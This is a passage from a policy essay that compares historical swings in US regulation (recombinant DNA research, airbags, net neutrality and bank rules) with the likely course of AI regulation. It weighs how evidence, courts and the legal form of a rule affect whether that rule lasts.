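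The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on that committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they contained no procedure for revision. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar prevented some of the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were.

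The strict rules of 1976 never came back, so regulation swung only once. The committee persisted, as Downs would have predicted, and in the 1980s it began reviewing gene therapy.

### Airbags and automatic seat belts, 1969 to 1998

The US Transportation Department required seat belts in new cars from 1967, but too few people wore them. In 1969 it proposed requiring passive restraints (airbags and automatic belts attached to the door), which protect occupants without any action on their part. Justice White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that, over about 60 rulemaking notices, the department had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded the requirement.

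From 1973 the department let carmakers satisfy the rule temporarily with a device that prevented the car from starting until people fastened their belts, a choice that did lasting damage. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the department from requiring it or even accepting it. Congress also banned continuous warning buzzers. An unpopular rule can therefore leave regulators with fewer powers than they had before.

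Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement for passive restraints in 1976 because he expected public resistance, although he thought they were technically and economically feasible. His successor, Brock Adams, reimposed it within months of taking office in 1977. Under President Reagan, the department delayed the rule and then rescinded it in 1981. In 1977 officials had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 the companies planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The department concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

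In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the rescission was arbitrary. It reasoned that if detachable belts were useless, the obvious answer was to require airbags, and the department hadn't written one sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point, and five also thought the department had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. The Court didn't restore the rule, but it held that an agency has to give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it does for issuing one.

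The next year Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule, phased in from 10 percent of cars in the 1987 model year to all cars in 1990. It would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population had passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers earned extra credit for cars with airbags. According to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), the three Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Buyers had begun to want them. When Congress required airbags in December 1991, in a bill mostly about transport spending, their spread was "virtually a foregone conclusion".

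The statute still allowed later corrections. Airbags were killing small but growing numbers of children in low-speed crashes, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) let carmakers install airbags that inflated less forcefully. The airbag requirement covered all new cars and light trucks by September 1998, 29 years after the first notice.

Officials probably overestimated how many lives passive restraints would save. In 1980 they forecast that the devices would save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them. By August 2003, when more than half of American cars and light trucks had two airbags, they estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives in total. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the forecast included automatic belts and many more people were wearing ordinary belts by 2003. Carmakers tended to overestimate what airbags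 would cost.

### Net neutrality, 2015 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In January 2014, a federal court struck down most of an earlier set of rules because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not classified broadband as a service it could regulate that way. In February 2015, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, like the telephone, and barred providers from blocking lawful traffic, slowing it, or selling priority.

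The FCC repealed most of its 2015 net neutrality rules in December 2017, after Trump's election, keeping little more than a requirement that providers disclose how they manage traffic. In April 2024, under Biden, it largely restored the rules. Every vote was 3–2 along party lines. Of the four cases, this one most clearly followed changes in party control, since no accident prompted the reversals and neither side had produced evidence that settled the argument.

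A federal appeals court stopped the swings on 2 January 2025, when it ruled that the law doesn't allow the FCC to treat broadband as a telecommunications service. Earlier courts had upheld both the 2015 order and most of the contradictory 2017 one, because *Chevron* deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Regulatory Oscillation* had blamed that doctrine for making such reversals possible. The Supreme Court abandoned it in June 2024, so the appeals court was free to decide for itself what the statute meant. Its ruling left no federal net neutrality rules, and a future FCC can't easily restore them by a new vote.

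Some state net neutrality rules survived, including California's 2018 law, written by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2019 a court refused to let the FCC impose a blanket ban on such laws, reasoning that an agency that had given up its authority over broadband could not forbid states to act. Defenders of state AI laws can make a similar argument.

### Bank regulation since 2010

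Crises have often led to new financial rules. Chicago Booth's *Why Less Regulation Isn't Necessarily Better* lists the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1933, after the 1929 crash; the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals; and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. Dodd-Frank created a consumer protection agency, restricted banks' trading with their own money, and required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

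The House voted in 2017 to repeal much of the law, but the attempt failed. A narrower bill to help small and mid-sized banks passed the Senate in March 2018, and an article in ProMarket that month described the "regulatory pendulum" as swinging back. The resulting law raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion but gave the largest banks little relief. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

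Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also its own supervisors and the lighter rules it had adopted after the 2018 law. Regulators proposed stricter capital requirements that July but had not finalized them when Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the acting head of the consumer agency told its staff to stop nearly all work, although the statute that created it was still in force.

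CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Presidential Pendulums in Finance* argues that presidents' growing involvement in financial regulation will speed up regulatory cycles. What happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fits that argument. The text of Dodd-Frank fits punctuated equilibrium better, because a large burst of change in 2010 was followed by a fairly small correction in 2018.

### What the cases have in common

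| Case | Trigger | Legal form | Size of the swing | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' warnings, with no accident | Conditions on research funding | From a pause on some experiments to an exemption for most | Years of experiments without harm |
| Airbags | Deaths on the road | Agency rules, then a statute | Suspended in 1976 and rescinded in 1981, each time in full | Consumer demand, then the 1991 statute |
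| Net neutrality | A court defeat in 2014, then changes of president | Agency orders | Nearly complete in 2017 and again in 2024 | The court ruling of January 2025 |
| Bank regulation | The 2008 crisis | Statute | Partial: one threshold rose fivefold and most of the law stayed | Not over |

The agency rules were almost completely reversed, while Congress only trimmed the banking statute. This is unsurprising, since a law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and an FCC rule needs three commissioners' votes. Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act followed the same pattern. The DNA guidelines had the weakest legal form of the four but still worked, because nearly everyone they covered depended on federal grants.

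Courts favoured the rule's supporters in 1983 and its opponents in 2025, and the two decisions have different implications for AI. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule for large training runs, *State Farm* would have required it to explain any repeal. But the rule depended on a statute from the Korean War, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's view of what such a statute allows. Trump could revoke Order 14110 without explaining why, because the *State Farm* requirement applies to agencies, not presidents.

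New evidence changed policy on recombinant DNA and on the force of airbags. In both cases, researchers or crash investigators could observe many similar trials, and officials could adjust the rules without starting again. Evidence had much less effect on net neutrality policy. Only in banking did a sudden disaster lead to a statute, and the smaller failure of 2023 didn't lead to another one.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Impact Assessment in the Age of Partisan Volatility* points out that repeated reversals also lead companies to see compliance spending as money they may lose. It suggests that leaving a mediocre rule in place is sometimes better than reversing it. A strategist could use that argument to defend an existing AI law, but opponents could equally use it against reviving one no longer in force.

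### How far the analogy with AI holds

People who write about AI risk have long looked to such precedents. The open letter of March 2023 argued that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. In 2015 Katja Grace, an AI researcher, studied Asilomar for MIRI as a possible example of early action against a technological risk. Asilomar is a better example of researchers slowing their own work before anyone was hurt than of acting years ahead, since the biologists were about to do the experiments that worried them.

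Dean Ball draws roughly the opposite lesson from history, that early rules can lock in a mistake. The ban on seat-belt interlocks supports him, because regulators lost a tool after using it badly. But officials loosened the DNA guidelines several times within six years, which counts against his view. Having a procedure for revising rules seems to matter more than when they are adopted.

These four cases can't show how often regulation swings. They are well known partly because the reversals were dramatic, and historians rarely write about rules that passed quietly and stayed in place. All four are also American. Someone who chose aviation safety or European chemicals regulation might conclude that rules mostly accumulate.

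The pendulum comparison also depends on the regulated technology staying the same. Airbags changed little between 1977 and 1984, so Dole could resume the argument nearly where Adams had left it. AI models changed enormously between Biden's order and Trump's order of June 2026, and the fixed compute threshold in the old reporting duty would fit them badly now. Even if political support for AI rules returns regularly, the drafts advocates saved from the last time may be out of date.

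A few companies build most frontier models, just as a few built most American cars. This concentration makes the industry easier to regulate but also better able to resist regulation. The Court wrote that carmakers "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". They gave in partly because Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler found that safety attracted customers. AI developers have less to gain from selling safety, because an airbag protects the person who pays for it, while protection against a catastrophe benefits everyone, including the customers of careless competitors. The government also can't use federal grants to influence frontier developers, as it did with DNA researchers, because the developers don't depend on them.

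The largest difference is in how people learn about the danger. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, so officials could count deaths and compare cars. Biologists had no deaths to count, but they could run many similar experiments. If *n* independent trials pass without an accident, the chance *p* of an accident in each one is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

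If 3,000 experiments have been safe, the risk per experiment is probably below one in a thousand. This estimate holds only if the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Experiments with a familiar strain of *E. coli* did, but a new AI model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had, so a year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that the next year's models are safe.

Small AI accidents may still happen before serious ones and serve as warnings. If they don't, the process that relaxed the DNA guidelines could relax AI rules just as the danger grows.
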